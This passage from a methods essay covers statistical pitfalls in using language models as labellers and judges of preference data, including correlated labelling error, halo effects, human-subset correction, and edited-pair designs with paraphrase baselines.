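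Labelling mistakes that are related to quality can create a spurious concept effect. Suppose the concept is "has a warm tone", which has no effect on the judge and is equally common in good and bad responses. In 80% of pairs, the labeller correctly identifies the warmer response. In the other 20%, it can't identify the warmer response and instead labels the better one as warmer, which wins 70% of the time. The measured win rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 54%. With 4,000 comparisons, the p-value is below one in a million, which would survive any correction in the studies discussed so far, and more comparisons would tend to lower it further without removing the error.

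| Labeller's mistakes | True win rate | Measured win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of pairs, at random | 56% | 54.8% |
| 10% of pairs, in favour of the better response | 50% | 54.0% |
| 10% of pairs, in favour of the better response | 47% | 51.6% |

The labeller is 90% accurate in every row, because picking the better response is right half the time. In the last row, the error turns a penalty into an advantage. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) likewise explains that random error weakens a coefficient, while error related to the variables under study can bias it in any direction. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that ignoring label errors can bias later analyses even when accuracy is above 90%.

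There is some evidence that language models' overall impressions affect their specific labels, which psychologists call a halo effect. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites research in which AI judges confused separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the correlation that remained between twelve AI judges' scores for different traits of an essay after a statistical model had removed the expected part. This correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. For human raters, it ranged from about zero on one set of essays to 0.26 on another, but according to the study, such values depend heavily on how they are calculated.

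Rao and Callison-Burch had their main AI judges consider one criterion at a time, following research that recommends this to avoid halo effects. Separate judgments prevent one label from influencing the next, but the labeller's impression of the response's overall quality can still affect each label. It is less likely to affect the answer to a concrete question, such as whether the response contains a numbered list, than the answer to a question about warmth.

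### How often labelling errors change the conclusion

*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested whether using a language model's labels instead of human labels changes a study's conclusions. It covered 37 labelling tasks from social science, such as detecting the stance of a tweet, and used 18 models to produce 13 million labels. For each of 2,361 hypotheses about a difference between two groups of texts, the researchers ran one regression with human labels and one with a model's labels, and compared the conclusions at the 0.05 significance threshold.

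With GPT-4o's labels, 26% of the hypotheses that were not significant with human labels became significant. Of those that were significant with human labels, 32% stopped being significant and 4% became significant in the opposite direction. Random labels produced false positives only 8% of the time, so many of GPT-4o's mistakes must have been related to the groups being compared. On one task, some labels that scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

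These figures probably overstate the risk today, because current models are much more capable than GPT-4o and the study found fewer wrong conclusions with better models. The human result is also an estimate, and when its p-value is close to 0.05, a few changed labels can move it across that threshold. Disagreements were most common near the threshold, but they also occurred far from it.

The choice of labeller gives researchers another way to get the result they want. When human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a significant difference 94% of the time, or 70% with only the seven best models. Researchers should therefore choose the model and prompt before looking at any effects, or report the results for every combination they tried.

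### Correcting with a human-labelled subset

Researchers can estimate a labeller's bias and remove it by having people label a random subset of the pairs. Suppose a language model labels "has a warm tone" in 10,000 pairs and the win rate is 54.0%. People then label 1,000 of those pairs, chosen at random. In this subset, the win rate is 54.2% with the model's labels and 50.1% with the human ones, so the model's labels give a win rate 4.1 points too high. The corrected estimate for all the pairs is 54.0 − 4.1 = 49.9%, which leaves no apparent effect.

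This is the basic idea of prediction-powered inference, one of the methods that *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reviews. If the labeller is 90% accurate, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.1 points, compared with 1.6 points for the 1,000 human labels alone. The advantage shrinks as the labeller gets less accurate, and in this simple version it disappears when the model disagrees with the humans on about a quarter of the pairs. Design-based supervised learning extends the correction to regressions. It works however biased the model's labels are, provided the researcher knows each pair's probability of being in the human-labelled subset and no probability is close to zero. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists a free software package for each method, ppi_py and dsl.

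*Large Language Model Hacking* also tested such corrections. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones left false positive rates of 30% to 38%. One correction method reduced the rate to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels, but corrected analyses missed real effects much more often, by as much as 60 percentage points in some settings. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the best balance of errors. A researcher who can collect 1,000 careful human labels should therefore check whether the model's labels add any precision before using them.

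*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* proposes a correction that replaces expensive human labels with labels from three or more imperfect labellers. Such a method must assume something about how the labellers' errors are related, because three AI labellers that all favour the better response could agree and all be wrong.

### Why sustainability loses

Even when a concept is named and labeled accurately, a significant effect doesn't show that the concept caused the preference. The penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment is a Δ of −34 points, the third-largest among the dataset's 31 concepts. Movva and colleagues attribute it to irrelevance. In one of their examples, a beginner wanted help building a website. The losing response began with the environmental impact of being online and recommended a host that runs on renewable energy, while the winning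 one began with the site's purpose and audience.

The way the dataset was built makes this explanation plausible. Its creators prompted one model to write four responses with "diverse values" to each request. As a result, many responses promote a value that has little to do with the question. Like sustainability, cultural or spiritual reflection loses (Δ = −25 points), as does a focus on luxury (−10). Responses that don't emphasise community ties gain 20 points, and those that don't emphasise technology gain 19. The most successful concept, at +36, is answering with practical suggestions instead of turning the question into an ethical or philosophical one.

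Irrelevance may not be the whole explanation. The coefficient for sustainability averages −0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.22 between annotators, so if the coefficients are normally distributed, about 10% of annotators favour these responses. Reading examples can suggest an explanation but can't measure how much of the penalty it accounts for. A better test would compare requests where sustainability matters, such as choosing a car, with requests where it doesn't. If irrelevance is the cause, the penalty should be much smaller in the first group.

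The distinction matters for training because a reward model can learn to penalise any mention of sustainability. Movva and colleagues warn that it may then do so even when a user asks about the environment.

### A gender swap and a paraphrase

The most direct way to test whether a property has a causal effect is to edit a text so that only that property changes. In practice, an edit always changes other things too, such as wording and rhythm, which language models can be sensitive to. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes about as much of the text but keeps its meaning.

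One study swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions where gender shouldn't affect the diagnosis. An 8-billion-parameter model changed its answer 14.9% of the time after the swap and 14.1% of the time after one sentence was paraphrased instead. The difference was not significant (p = 0.27), so the 14.9% figure alone doesn't show a gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase (p = 0.038). This is weak evidence of a small gender effect, and it would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the two models.

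Yang and colleagues then reanalysed an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice. They tested four edits, three questions, five measures of change and two models, or 120 combinations. Only five were significant after a Bonferroni correction within groups of 12 tests, but that is ten times the 120 × 0.05/12 = 0.5 we would expect by chance. Without the correction, we would expect 120 × 0.05 = 6 significant results by chance, so a count of five could be due to chance.

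The five results are best read as a single finding, that the smaller model probably reacts to colourful language. All of them come from that model and from one edit, which added exclamations and words like "really". They cover only two of the three questions, and the different measures use the same model's responses to the same cases.

None of the gender edits had a significant effect, but this doesn't prove that gender has none. There were only 100 cases, and on one question the smaller model's answer was yes for 99 of them, which left almost no room for change. Yang and colleagues also point out that a paraphrase can accidentally alter the meaning, which makes the baseline too high and real effects harder to detect.

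The method can detect real effects. Swapping the patient's gender changed the smaller model's answer about whether the patient was male 87% of the time, 84 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. In 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, making the person female moved another model towards "nurse". The swap changed that model's final answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, but the shift in its probabilities was consistent and highly significant. Measuring the direction of a change can therefore reveal an effect that barely shows up in a count of changed answers.

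### Building edited pairs for preferences

Preference researchers face the same problem when they ask a language model to add a joke to a response. The model may also correct a typo or tidy a sentence, and the judge may reward those changes instead of the joke. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting twice. In a study of jokes, a language model would add a joke to a response and then remove the joke from that rewrite. The researchers would compare the two rewrites and ignore the original, so both texts would have had the same tidying.

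One test of the method used film reviews, with typos added only to reviews that began with a vowel. One such review had a reward of −7.6. When a language model rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Rewriting the second version to begin with a vowel again left the reward at −5.6, so the typos explained the whole difference. Comparing only the first two versions would have wrongly attributed the difference to the initial vowel. The method is accurate if unintended changes are equally likely when a rewrite adds the concept and when it removes it, and if those changes affect the reward equally with and without the concept.

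Bharadwaj and colleagues used this procedure to build 100 pairs for each of five concepts, and collected three human judgements per pair. AI judges chose the more flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, while the human majority chose it about half the time. Rewriting twice can't separate the effect of a concept from the effect of something the edit always adds with it. In the paper's example of a longer response, the extra words include new information about how often to exercise, so a judge might prefer the response for that information rather than its length.

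A paraphrase baseline shows how much of an effect comes from editing alone. For jokes, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Take responses without jokes and have a language model add one joke to each, changing nothing else.
2. From the same originals, make neutral versions that change the same share of the words and add a serious sentence as long as the joke.
3. Have the judge compare each version with the original, in random order.
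4. Test whether the joking version beats the original more often than the neutral version does.

Suppose there are 400 originals. The joking version beats the original 240 times, or 60% (p = 0.00006). But the neutral version also beats the original 228 times, or 57%, so most of the apparent preference for jokes came from the editing. If the two results differ for 100 of the originals, 56 favouring the joke and 44 the neutral version, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.23.

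The edits being compared have to be similar in size because larger paraphrases have larger effects. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed text rose from 5% to 60%. The researcher should also include an edit that ought to matter, such as an obvious factual error, to check that the judge notices differences. Using several editing models reduces the risk that the result depends on one model's bad jokes, but all edits of the same original belong to one cluster.

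Edited pairs support a narrower claim than the original data. They show what happens when a particular model adds a joke to a particular kind of response. Reber and colleagues note that adding a property can have a different effect from removing it. A joke the writer planned from the start may also work better than one inserted later.

A researcher could use the same design to settle the question about sustainability, adding a sentence about the environment to one copy of a response and an equally long, equally irrelevant sentence on another subject, such as local history, to a second copy. If the two copies win equally often against the original, annotators are penalising the digression. If the environmental copy wins less often, they also object to the subject.
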